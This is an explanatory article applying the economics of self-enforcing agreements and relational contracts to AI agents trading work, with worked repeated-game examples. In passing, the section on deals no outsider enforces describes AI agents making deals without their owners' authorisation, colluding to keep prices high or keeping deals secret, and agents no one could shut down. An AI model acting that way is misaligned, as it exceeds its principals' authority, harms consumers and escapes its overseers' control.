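# Self-enforcing agreements among AI agents with no outside enforcer

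## What it means for an agreement to enforce itself

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps only because doing so leaves it better off than breaking the agreement would, given how the others will respond. It has no external enforcer, such as a court, state or platform, that can make the parties keep their word. Economists developed the theory with firms and workers in mind, but it applies equally to AI agents, which are AI systems that take general instructions and then plan, trade and make commitments with little human oversight.

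Suppose two AI agents trade work every day. One cleans data for the other, which writes software tests in return. They send each day's batch at the same moment, so neither can inspect the other's work before sending its own. Careful work uses computing time, while a careless batch uses almost none. If nobody outside the pair will penalise a careless batch, only the prospect of future trades can keep the arrangement going.

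In *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) describes agreements in which the parties alone judge whether a violation has occurred. No third party estimates the damage or decides whether the violation was an accident, and the injured side's only recourse is to end the agreement. A party thinking of cheating therefore weighs what it would gain against the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out and left.

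The idea developed separately in law and economics. In law, Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) reported that manufacturers seldom used legal sanctions against one another, and in the 1970s Ian Macneil treated contracts as continuing relations. In economics, Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) showed that players who meet repeatedly can sustain outcomes they could not sustain in a single meeting. Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) applied the same reasoning to ordinary dealings.

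### Deals that no outsider will enforce

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, describe the tradition behind textbook economics as holding that market exchange would be impossible without a third party to punish theft and broken promises. AI agents can lack that third party for several reasons, most plainly because courts do not recognise them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that access to courts has long depended on legal identity. In ancient Athens a person needed citizenship to take a contract to court, and a firm today must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there. AI agents have no comparable system. Lawmakers could require each agent to register under a person or firm that answers for its actions, or they could grant agents legal personhood, which would mean giving them assets in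 their own name for a court to seize.

For now, the nearest thing to a legal party is whoever runs the agent. If the purchasing agents of two companies agree on a sale, the companies may well be able to sue each other over it. But under ordinary agency law, as Hadfield and Koh note, a principal is responsible only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and it is hard to say what authority an instruction such as "go make $1 million" confers. The deals most clearly beyond the reach of the courts are those that agents make on their own behalf or without their owners' authorisation.

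Other deals have no enforcer because of what they contain. Two pricing agents that agree to keep prices high cannot ask a court to enforce the agreement, since most legal systems forbid it. A lawful deal also has no enforcer if the parties must keep it secret, because suing would mean disclosing it.

The parties may also be too strong for anyone to compel. A state that breaks a treaty rarely faces a body able to force it to comply, and many treaties last because the signatories expect to go on dealing with each other. An AI agent would be in a similar position if no one could seize its resources or shut it down, though this case is still hypothetical.

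### One round, and three ways to make it work

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model for the exchange of data and tests. Each agent either cooperates by sending careful work or defects by sending a careless batch. Each cell gives agent A's payoff first and agent B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

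A gets more by defecting whatever B does, earning 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. If they meet only once, both defect and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Taking turns defecting is also worse than cooperating every time, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

A court can fix this in a single round. According to *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023), the usual remedy in both common-law and civil-law countries is expectation damages, under which whoever breaks the contract pays for the harm. In the table, if A defects while B cooperates, B receives 0 instead of the 3 it expected, so A owes B 3. That leaves A with 2, so A would do better to cooperate and get 3, even if the two never meet again.

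Code can impose a similar penalty without a judge. Each agent locks up a deposit worth 3, and a program returns the deposit if the batch passes a check or gives it to the other side if the batch fails. People usually call this a "smart contract", and it works for parties with no legal standing. But the program can act only on what it can measure, such as whether a file arrived or a test suite ran, so careless work may pass. The agreement also still relies on an external enforcer, because a platform or blockchain network has to hold the deposits and run the program.

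A relational contract is a self-enforcing agreement sustained by the value of the parties' future dealings. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, explain why anyone would choose one when courts are available. The parties to a formal contract must specify it in advance, in terms that a third party can verify afterwards. A relational contract can depend on things that only the two parties observe, or that are impractical to specify beforehand. For example, a judge could establish that software tests arrived on Tuesday, but the agent using them might never be able to prove whether they caught the faults that mattered, even though it would know. Because outsiders can't check such terms, they can't enforce them, so each side must value the future relationship enough not to renege.

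The forms mix in practice. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that still had important gaps, which informal agreements covered. Something similar may be true of machines. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Haupt and colleagues (2022) in which reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards, cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other. They add that real contracts are often incomplete or unenforceable, and ask how to build agents that can fill the gaps through shared norms, as people do. Agents that can read each other's source code may have another way to cooperate, which works even if they meet only once.

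### How tomorrow's dealings replace the court

Now suppose the two agents play the same game, called the stage game, every day with no fixed last day, since a known last day can make the reasoning below fail. To compare a gain today with losses spread over the future, each agent weights tomorrow's payoff relative to today's by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1.

The discount factor reflects an agent's patience, meaning how little it devalues a payoff for coming later, and the probability that there will be a next round. Fahn and colleagues describe discount factors as capturing both time preferences and the stability of the relationship. Baker and colleagues give the usual reading of an "infinitely" repeated game, in which the parties either live forever or die together at a random date.

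Multiply the two. An agent that marks down tomorrow's payoff by 1 per cent has a patience of 0.99. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the pair will deal again tomorrow (an operator might shut one of them down, or swap it for a newer model), then

δ = 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594.

For this agent, a payoff of 3 tomorrow is worth about 1.78 today. Although the agent is almost perfectly patient, it discounts tomorrow's payoff by about two fifths because the interaction may end before then. Perfect patience would raise its discount factor δ only to 0.6.

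Suppose both agents follow a trigger strategy, which means they cooperate until one of them breaks the agreement and then punish the defection. Under grim trigger, the harshest version, once either agent defects, both defect in every later round. This holds the agreement together if each agent gets at least as much by keeping to it as by breaking it.

Call the value of cooperating forever V. It consists of 3 today plus the same prospect again tomorrow, weighted by δ:

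V = 3 + δV, which gives V = 3 / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects today collects 5. From tomorrow its partner defects every day, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, for 1 a day. The value of defecting is therefore

5 + δ × 1 / (1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 5δ + δ, or 4δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 1/2.

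The agreement holds for the pair with δ = 0.594, because cooperating is worth about 7.39 to each agent and defecting about 6.46. If the chance of another round drops from 60 to 50 per cent, δ falls to 0.495. Cooperating is then worth 5.94 and defecting 5.98, so the agreement narrowly fails even though the agents are as patient as before.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. It equals the temptation (what a party gains at once by cheating, here 5 − 3) divided by the gap between the cheat's payoff and the punishment payoff (here 5 − 1), which gives 1/2. If a lone defector could get 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 6/8, and the pair at 0.594 could no longer rely on each other to cooperate. Temptation grows with the size of the deal. Economists including Jonathan Levin (2003) have used this comparison to derive a limit on what parties can credibly promise.

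If an agent cannot gain by defecting today, it cannot gain by planning to defect next week either, because as long as both agents have cooperated, they face the same situation every day. The threat to keep defecting once somebody has defected is also credible, because a partner who expects defection in return earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When no party can gain by departing from its strategy at any point, including after someone has cheated, the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) model self-enforcing employment contracts this way, following the game theorist Robert Aumann's suggestion that the equilibrium points of a game can be viewed as self-enforcing agreements.

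### What the folk theorem promises

Grim trigger is one of many self-enforcing arrangements. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists in the 1950s all knew it before anyone had published it. According to the theorem, repeated play can sustain almost any division of payoffs possible in the game, provided the players care enough about the future and each gets more than it could secure against hostile partners. In the game above, that minimum is 1 per round. Friedman's paper proved a version in which threats are credible and players discount future payoffs, at a time when, as the game theorists Fudenberg and Maskin later remarked, most work on such equilibria assumed no discounting.

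"Almost any division" includes lopsided ones. Suppose A cooperates every day and B, with A's consent, defects every third day. Over three days A averages 2 and B about 3.67. Both do better than 1, so the arrangement can enforce itself if δ is high enough. A puts up with regular exploitation because the alternative is worse.

Permanent defection, which amounts to having no agreement, is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, including values very close to 1. If B will defect every day whatever happens, A's best reply is to defect every day, and the same goes for B. Raising δ past the threshold therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and two very patient agents that expect each other to defect will both keep defecting. Rasmusen (1999), reviewing a book on self-enforcing agreements, points out that because the folk theorem leaves infinitely many subgame-perfect equilibria,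 theorists have to add extra structure before they can predict anything interesting. Agents in a real deal also need something extra to settle on one equilibrium, perhaps talking beforehand or a shared convention.

Grim trigger's threat is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because punishment lowers the punisher's payoff from 3 to 1 along with the cheat's. After a defection, both agents would gain by agreeing to forget it and start again, and an agent that foresees this has less to fear from cheating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games the prospect of such talks strictly limits how much cooperation the parties can sustain. Grim trigger also leaves no room for error. The derivation assumed that each agent sees exactly what the other did, but if one agent mistook a single good batch for a bad one, cooperation would end permanently.

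A milder rule helps with both problems. After a defection, the cheat must cooperate for one round while its partner defects and gets 5, and then both go back to cooperating. The partner has no reason to call off the punishment, because it gains from it, and a misunderstanding leads to only one bad day. But this rule has a higher threshold. Over the round of cheating and the round of punishment, the cheat gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3, so the rule deters cheating only if δ is at least 2/3, which the pair at 0.594 would not meet.

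## How large a promise future dealings can support

In the daily exchange of data for tests, the gain from cheating was always 2. Agents that can pay each other choose how much to promise, and the theory of relational contracts sets an upper limit on the promises they can expect each other to keep.

Suppose agent A buys a market forecast from agent B every day. A careful forecast is worth 16 to A and costs B 10 in computing time. A careless one is worth nothing and costs nothing. Both agents can tell which kind B delivered, but neither could prove it to an outsider. If they stop trading, each gets 0, so trading careful forecasts creates a surplus of 16 − 10 = 6 a day.

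B will work carefully only if careful work earns it at least 10 more than careless work. A can't achieve this by paying everything in advance, because B would keep the money either way. So A promises to pay a bonus of at least 10 after seeing the forecast. But by then A already has the forecast, so it is tempted to keep the money.

### The limit on discretionary payments

Under Telser's rule, A will pay only if the future trade it would lose by not paying is worth at least as much to it as the money it would keep. Klein and Leffler argued that a seller will keep up its quality if its price includes a premium over cost, because a seller that cheats loses the premium on later sales. Employers can use wages in the same way. Fahn and colleagues give the example of a firm that pays its security guards more than they could earn elsewhere and dismisses any it catches asleep. But without a court,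 paying a high wage today does not commit the firm to paying one tomorrow, so the firm's own promise needs support too.

Bull (1987) modelled such promises inside a firm as a repeated game. MacLeod and Malcomson then worked out every pattern of pay and performance that a firm and a worker could sustain when both might cheat. Levin (2003) expressed the condition as a limit on payments:

spread of discretionary payments ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × surplus

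A discretionary payment is one that a party could withhold with no penalty except damage to the relationship. The spread is the most that A might owe B, after a good forecast, minus the least, after a bad one. The least can be negative, meaning that B owes A a refund. The fraction δ/(1 − δ) = δ + δ² + δ³ + … is today's value of receiving 1 in every round from tomorrow on. The surplus is what the two gain together per round over their fallbacks.

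With a surplus of 6, the limit rises steeply with δ:

| δ | δ / (1 − δ) | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 594 |

The forecast trade needs a spread of 10, which future dealings can support only if δ is at least 0.625. The trade works easily at δ = 0.9 and fails at δ = 0.5. The pair from the earlier example, with δ = 0.594, could support a spread of only about 8.8, so they could not trade forecasts on these terms.

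The limit depends on the joint surplus because the agents can arrange their payments so that each one's temptation to break the agreement matches what it would lose by doing so. Suppose δ is 0.7 and they split the surplus evenly, 3 a day each. Losing 3 a day from tomorrow would cost either agent 7 in today's terms, so neither will pay more than 7 to save the relationship, and A can't be relied on to pay a bonus of 10. But A could pay 7 in advance and add 6 if the forecast is careful, with B refunding 6 if it is careless. B then earns 13 − 10 = 3 from careful work and 7 − 6 = 1 from careless work, so it does careful work. B's pay differs by 12 between the two cases, which is within the joint limit of 14, and neither agent pays more than 6 after delivery.

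MacLeod and Malcomson showed that the two sides' separate conditions merge into a single one, which is necessary and sufficient as long as each party gets at least its outside option. As Fahn and colleagues point out, this separates whether a deal can enforce itself from how the gain is divided. According to their survey, Levin extended many of these results to cases where the worker has private information about effort or productivity. The result requires something like money, because agents that can only trade favours can't always move the surplus to the side that needs it, and then each side's condition has to hold separately.

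### Smaller steps and pooled agreements

Suppose B could do a one-time job for A that costs B 90, is worth 180 to A and is useless to anyone else. If B finished it and then asked for 90, A would lose nothing by refusing, so B would never start. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Pitchford and Snyder (2004) analysed a way around it in which the seller invests a little at a time and the buyer pays for each instalment because otherwise it would lose the rest.

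At δ = 0.9, B could do work costing 40 in the first round, then about 22, then about 12, with each instalment five-ninths the size of the one before. A repays B's cost on each delivery. When the first payment of 40 falls due, the rest of the job is worth exactly 40 to A in today's terms, which is just enough to make A pay. Pitchford and Snyder found that the instalments have to shrink. In this example, they shrink because A loses less by walking away when less work is left. There can't be a final instalment, because A would refuse to pay for it. The delay reduces the pair's gain by a ninth at δ = 0.9 and by about 1 per cent at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.5 or below, no schedule of this kind works.

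Agents also have reason to start small when they don't know each other's intentions. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who set the stakes together, after which each decides privately whether to cooperate or betray the other. Neither knows at first which kind of partner it has, and low stakes limit the damage from an early betrayal while they find out. The companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, reports that two well-disposed partners can cooperate however pessimistic they initially are about each other. A large opening deal between strangers might never get started.

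The parties can also pool several agreements, so that breaking one ends them all. Suppose δ is 0.6, which makes the multiplier 1.5. The forecast trade then supports a spread of 9 but needs 10, so it fails on its own. But B also cleans data for A, a job that costs B 2 and creates a surplus of 4. That agreement supports 6 and needs only 2. If B stops both kinds of work whenever A withholds either bonus, the pooled limit is 15 and the two jobs together need 12, so both hold. Pooling two identical forecast trades would not help, because neither has spare capacity and together they would support 18 and need 20.

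The usual reference for this reasoning is Bernheim and Whinston (1990), who applied it to firms that compete in several markets. Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, applied it to a firm with many workers. If all the workers stop making an effort whenever the firm breaks its word to any one of them, only the sum of their individual conditions has to hold. This requires each worker to be able to see how the firm treats the others. Pooling makes a difference only at intermediate values of δ, because no promise holds when δ is close to 0 and separate promises suffice when it is close to 1.

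Pooling makes agreements harder to change. When business conditions shift, the firm has to explain its new terms to everyone, and a misunderstanding can make every relationship break down at once. In Levin's model the parties therefore leave their terms alone after small shocks, and in an unstable environment a firm may do better to divide its workforce into tiers with separate expectations. He cites Microsoft, which in the 1980s and 1990s employed thousands of long-serving temporary workers, gave them orange badges instead of blue ones and barred them from company social clubs. An AI agent that pooled its deals with hundreds of suppliers would run the same risk, because it could lose every deal over a single disputed delivery.

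### Why a better alternative can sink the deal

The surplus counts only what the parties gain over their fallbacks, so improving a fallback lowers the limit. Suppose a marketplace opens where A can buy a mediocre forecast and B can sell its computing time, for a combined 4 a day. Their own trade still produces 6, but the surplus drops to 2. At δ = 0.7 the limit falls from 14 to under 5, below the 10 that the trade needs. The agents end up making 4 a day through the marketplace, down from 6 before it opened. Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about firms, which may be unable to improve on even a mediocre spot market because anyone who reneges can turn to it.

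If a new partner would be exactly as good as the present one, the surplus is zero and so is the limit, no matter how patient the agent is (how high δ is). Ghosh and Ray, whose work Fahn and colleagues summarise, study markets like this, where partners are easy to find and nobody can see how a newcomer behaved before. Cooperation survives there if social norms make new relationships unproductive at first, because a cheat then has to go through that period again. Starting small therefore also makes the fallback worse.

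Parties can worsen their fallback in other ways. Che and Yoo (2001) analysed how an employer should pay two workers who can see each other's effort. In a single round, paying each worker for outdoing the other gives the stronger incentive. Over many rounds, it may be better to reward them when both do well, because a worker who shirks then loses more once the other stops trying. Two AI agents might get a similar effect by building tools useful only for working together, provided neither could quickly adapt them for another partner.

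A partly enforceable contract can damage a relational one in the same way the marketplace does. Suppose a program holding A's deposit can check that a forecast arrived and covers the right products, which is enough to support a trade worth 4 a day. Even if the program also guarantees 3 of the 10 that B needs, the other 7 is still discretionary. That exceeds the limit of just under 5, so the better deal collapses. Whether formal terms help depends on what the parties would do after a breach. If they would keep trading under the formal contract, improving it raises the value of their fallback and weakens the relational part, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found in work that Fahn and colleagues review. If they would stop trading, better formal terms don't change the fallback and so strengthen the relationship.

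How large a promise future dealings can support also depends on who holds the goods. If B delivers the forecast before A pays, A can withhold the bonus and still use the forecast. If B keeps the file locked until payment, A would still have to pay at least what the file would fetch elsewhere, so it gains less by reneging. In Baker and colleagues' model, though, a seller that owns the goods has an incentive to make them attractive to other buyers, which improves its bargaining position but may not help its partner. It may also be tempted to sell elsewhere when outside prices jump. They conclude that ownership should go to whichever side's ownership allows the best relational contract.

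So far both agents have known each other's fallbacks. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied what happens when one party's fallback is private. If that party sets the terms, it wants to understate its fallback, because a partner who thinks the fallback is poor will believe a promise of a large bonus. It can then take the work and leave without paying. If the other party sets the terms, the party with the private fallback prefers to overstate it to get a larger share. An AI agent that negotiates with many partners at once would often have a private fallback, since none of them can see its other offers.

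### Whether the parties would carry out the threat

All these limits assume that an agent that cheats loses its share of the surplus. But a threat by B to stop trading for good has the same weakness as grim trigger, since B would lose its own share by carrying it out. Farrell and Maskin considered such threats inconsistent because parties who believe that cooperation is possible have no reason to give it up after one of them has cheated. Agents that can message each other with almost no effort can easily reopen the deal.

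Taken to its limit, the objection would mean that repetition could not sustain any cooperation, because no threat would work if the past never mattered. Farrell and Maskin take a middle position. After a breach, the parties can move to a different way of continuing their agreement, but not to one that leaves both worse off than some other continuation of the same agreement would. They call an agreement that meets this condition "weakly renegotiation-proof", and grim trigger does not meet it.

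The condition in Farrell and Maskin's main theorem is that, for each party, some way of playing keeps that party below its share of the agreement, even if it makes its best reply, while giving the other party at least its own share. In the exchange of data for tests, the milder punishment, in which the cheat cooperates while its partner defects, meets this condition. The partner gets 5, and the cheat could get at most 1 even by refusing to cooperate, whereas each normally gets 3.

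At a discount factor of 0.594, one day of this penance is too little to deter cheating, but two days are enough. A cheat gains 2 at once and then loses 3 on each of the next two days, a loss worth about 2.84 today. The cheat will also serve the penance, because two days of unpaid work followed by renewed cooperation are worth about 2.61, compared with 2.46 for defecting forever. If the penance lasted three days, the cheat would rather let the relationship end. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit van Damme with the stronger result that, in the prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation-proof cooperation is possible at exactly the same discount factors as cooperation backed by threats that ignore renegotiation.

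Other games leave less room for agreements. When two identical firms compete on price, Farrell and Maskin find that they can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least nearly a third of it, however patient they are. Without renegotiation, sufficiently patient firms could sustain far more lopsided splits. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where both players lose if they choose the same thing, repetition adds nothing. That game is unusual. Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that in almost every two-player game, sufficiently patient players have at least one efficient agreement that is weakly renegotiation-proof. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their sufficient conditions and repaired the proof by making the conditions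 slightly stricter.

Agents that can pay each other have a simpler answer, which Fahn and colleagues trace to Levin's 2003 paper. After A withholds the bonus, the two keep trading forecasts, but on terms that give A 0 a day and B all 6. A loses as much as it would from a permanent split. Neither can propose terms that both would prefer, because the trade already produces all the surplus it can. The limit of δ/(1 − δ) times the surplus therefore still holds when they can renegotiate. Pearce and Stacchetti, as Fahn and colleagues report, object that this requires every possible continuation to be one that the parties can't jointly improve on, a strong assumption that doesn't match how people think and act.

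It also assumes that B can hold A to 0 after a breach, when A could instead haggle. In Miller and Watson's version of the theory, the parties bargain at the start of every round, and the outcome depends on what each would get if the talks failed and on how much bargaining power each has. A punishment then works only by changing what happens when they disagree, which limits the punishments available and so the amount of cooperation. In the theory as MacLeod, Malcomson and Levin developed it, bargaining power affects only how the parties divide the surplus. In Miller and Watson's version it also affects the size of the surplus, which in an employment relationship grows with the worker's bargaining power. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Miller, Olsen and Watson, 2020) extends the analysis to parties that renegotiate informal promises alongside long-term terms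 that a court would enforce.

Economists still disagree about how to model these talks. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* also treats the negotiations as part of the game, and its model always has at least one renegotiation-proof outcome, which some earlier definitions could not guarantee. In the forecast trade, the choice of model determines how much of the 54 at δ = 0.9 is available. If A normally keeps the whole surplus and B can hold it to its fallback after a breach, A will honour a bonus of up to 54. If A could instead negotiate its way back to half the surplus, it would lose only 3 a day after a breach and would honour no more than 27.

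## What happens when the end of the dealings is known

The agents that trade cleaned data for software tests had no fixed last day. Suppose instead that their project needs exactly ten exchanges and both know it. Suppose too that neither discounts later payoffs, the assumption most favorable to cooperation, so each adds up what it earns over the ten rounds. Cooperating throughout would earn each agent 30, but standard theory predicts that both will defect in all ten rounds and earn 10 each.

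### Working backwards from round ten

Round 10 is the last, so neither agent can punish the other afterward for defecting. Both therefore defect, as they would if they met only once.

In round 9, both agents can foresee that they will defect in round 10. Each will get 1 in that round whatever it does now, so round 10 adds 1 to every payoff in the table. If its partner cooperates now, an agent gets a total of 6 over the two rounds by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. So both defect in round 9 too.

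The same step works for any round r. If both agents will defect in every later round, whatever has happened before, those rounds are worth a fixed 10 − r to each. Defecting in round r then gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so both defect in round r too. The condition holds when r = 9, so the conclusion carries back one round at a time to round 1. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and its result unraveling. A project of a thousand rounds unravels the same way.

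When both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is last, defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that the players still defect in every round under Nash equilibrium, a looser standard that allows threats nobody would want to carry out.

Bonuses also fail when the last day is known. On the last day of the forecast trade, A has no later surplus to protect, so it won't pay a bonus and B won't do careful work. That day then produces no surplus to support a bonus the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a population whose members change partners every round and can each give up some of their own payoff to give their partner a larger benefit. If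 the last round is known, nobody ever gives, even if everyone can see everyone else's past actions.

The proof requires more than both agents knowing which round is last. In round 10, self-interest is enough to make an agent defect. In round 9, each agent must also know that the other is self-interested, and in round 8 each must know that the other knows this. By round 1 the argument needs nine such layers of knowledge. It also assumes that the agents calculate exactly and that the stage game has a single equilibrium. Cooperation can return when any of these assumptions fails.

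### Keeping something at stake until the end

When a prisoner's dilemma is repeated a known number of times, the last round goes the same way whatever came before, because a single round has only one equilibrium. Some other games have more than one. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) shows that if each party does better in one equilibrium of the single round than in another, a long enough repeated game can come close to almost any division of payoffs.

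Suppose the two agents can also spend a day on a joint job. Each of them gets 2 if both turn up and nothing if only one does. An agent that expects its partner to turn up will turn up too, so the joint job is an equilibrium of the single round. Mutual defection, which gives each agent 1, is also an equilibrium. The agents can now agree to exchange careful work for seven rounds and do the joint job in the last three, which earns each of them 27 in total. If either cheats, both will defect until the end. An agent that cheats in round 7 gains 2 but then loses 1 in each of the three remaining rounds, so it ends up worse off. An agent that cheats earlier loses more.

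This threat has the weakness that Farrell and Maskin found in grim trigger. After someone cheats in round 7, both agents would rather do the joint job than defect. If they can talk and agree to do it anyway, the cheat loses nothing. The exchange of careful work then can't be sustained, and the agents do the joint job every day, for 20 each. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that as the game gets longer, the payoffs that can be sustained despite such talks converge either on a single outcome, as here, or on a connected set of efficient ones.

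A shared deposit can avoid this weakness, because the victim profits from the punishment. In Benoit and Krishna (1998), *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, the parties to a prisoner's dilemma pay into a joint account at the start. At the end each names a division of the money, and each gets its share only if they name the same one. For the data and tests, deposits of 3 each are enough. If both agents have kept their word, they split the 6 evenly. If one has cheated, they name a split that gives the cheat 0.5 and the victim 5.5. An agent that cheats in round 10 then gains 2 but loses 2.5 of its deposit. If the cheat expects the victim to name this split, it does better to name it too, since any other choice would leave it with nothing. The agents can now cooperate in all ten rounds.

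Someone outside the pair still has to hold the money, but the holder does not need to know who cheated, or even what the agents were trading. The arrangement can therefore protect careful work that no program could check. Benoit and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give to retiring employees may serve the same purpose. The watch is worth little compared with a lifetime's wages, but it may be enough to keep employees working properly in their last few weeks.

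### Imperfect calculation and limited memory

Cooperation can also survive a known end if the parties settle for replies that are close to their best ones. Radner (1980), in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*, studied firms that do this. A cartel of any duration can be an equilibrium if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms. If there are many firms and the industry's life is short, every equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

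If both agents play grim trigger in the ten-round exchange, the most either can gain by departing from it is 2, by defecting in round 10. That averages 0.2 a round over ten rounds and 0.002 over a thousand. An agent that ignores differences this small will keep to the agreement. But averaging makes the sacrifice look smaller than it is at the moment of choice, as Benoit and Krishna (1998) point out. In round 10 the agent accepts 3 when it could have 5. An agent built to maximise its earnings has little reason to overlook that difference, since the last round is the easiest to calculate.

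A dislike of cheating would work better than inattention. Benoit and Krishna show that cooperation can last the whole game if players dislike cheating just enough to offset the gain from it in one round, even if they feel this dislike only after a history of cooperation. The equivalent in an AI agent would be a trained reluctance to break its word that outweighs a gain of 2. Some language models may have this reluctance. Affonso (2026) found, in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, that several models cooperated in more than half of the rounds they knew were the last.

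Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept exact maximisation but limited the players' memory. He modelled each player as an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states whose current state determines its move. To cooperate for nine rounds with a partner that keeps cooperating and then defect in the tenth, a machine needs ten states, one for each round. A machine with fewer states can't defect only in the last round. According to Neyman's survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, his 1985 theorem also implies that almost full cooperation is an equilibrium of a long enough game even when the number of states is a large power of the number of rounds.

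The survey also shows that the result fails when the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because the machines can then play any strategy and permanent defection returns. This takes little memory, since n bits of storage give a machine 2ⁿ states. Recording whether the partner cooperated takes one bit a round, so 1,000 bits are enough to remember everything a partner did in 1,000 rounds. Any AI agent that keeps a log of its dealings has more than that. Memory limits are therefore unlikely to sustain agreements between AI agents unless their designers impose them.

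### Doubt about which round is the last

The discount factor δ already allows for a constant risk that dealings will stop. But the chance of another round may fall over time, as in a project nearing completion. Benoit and Krishna's 1998 paper has an example in which this chance starts near 1 and declines towards 1/2 without reaching it, so no round is known in advance to be the last. Each party gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a party that cooperates alone gets −3.

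If a lone defector gets 4, cooperation needs at least a 1/2 chance of another round. The chance always exceeds 1/2, and the parties can cooperate if it declines slowly enough. If a lone defector gets 5, cooperation needs a chance of at least 3/5. The chance eventually drops below 3/5 for good, which makes cooperation impossible from then on, and the agreement unravels back to the first round however slowly the chance declines. An agreement can therefore unravel even without a last round, if everyone can foresee a time after which it could no longer support itself.

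Parties with a fixed ending can cooperate if they are very slightly unsure of when it comes. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Common knowledge means that both know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. In Neyman's construction, the players' estimates of the number are always within a fixed margin and almost always exact. Their knowledge of each other's knowledge usually extends through many layers, but far fewer than there are rounds. Backward induction needs about one layer per round, so it stops before it reaches the first round.

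Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, considers players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even when the deadlines are so strongly correlated that each player can guess the other's quite well. Her main application is a partnership nearing dissolution. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium, as with the folk theorem.

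### Doubt about the partner

In many experiments, people cooperate for much of a game whose length they know, although backward induction rules this out. Kreps and colleagues explain this cooperation by keeping the known ending and giving one player a small doubt about what kind of partner it has.

In a simplified version, agent A has k rounds left and believes that B plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise defects in every round. Suppose A cooperates until the last round and defects there, switching to defection at once if B defects. Against grim trigger, A earns 3 in each of the first k − 1 rounds and 5 in the last, a total of 3k + 2. Against a constant defector, A earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, a total of k − 1. If A instead defects from the start, it earns 5 + (k − 1) = k + 4 against grim trigger and k against a constant defector.

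Cooperating is thus better by 2k − 2 if B plays grim trigger and worse by 1 if B is a defector. It pays on average if

p(2k − 2) ≥ 1 − p, which gives p ≥ 1 / (2k − 1).

| Rounds left (k) | Smallest p at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 5.3% |
| 50 | 1.0% |

With ten rounds left, A risks losing 1 for a chance to gain 18, so A has reason to cooperate if it thinks there is at least about a 5 per cent chance that its partner will cooperate but punish defection. A partner that cooperated unconditionally would give A no reason to cooperate, because A could defect and get 5 in every round.

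The example leaves out a self-interested B. Such a B has a reason to imitate grim trigger, since A will keep cooperating while it thinks B may be committed to it. B can collect 3 a round and then defect shortly before it expects A to. A can foresee this and would want to defect even earlier, so the simple plan of waiting until the last round to defect no longer works.

Kreps and colleagues analysed this harder game with tit-for-tat in place of grim trigger. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. If B makes a move that a tit-for-tat player wouldn't make, A learns that B is self-interested. The unraveling argument then applies to the rest of the game, and both defect until the end. B therefore loses all future cooperation by defecting first, which isn't worthwhile while enough rounds remain. A can test B by cooperating, which risks only a small loss.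 As a result, the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

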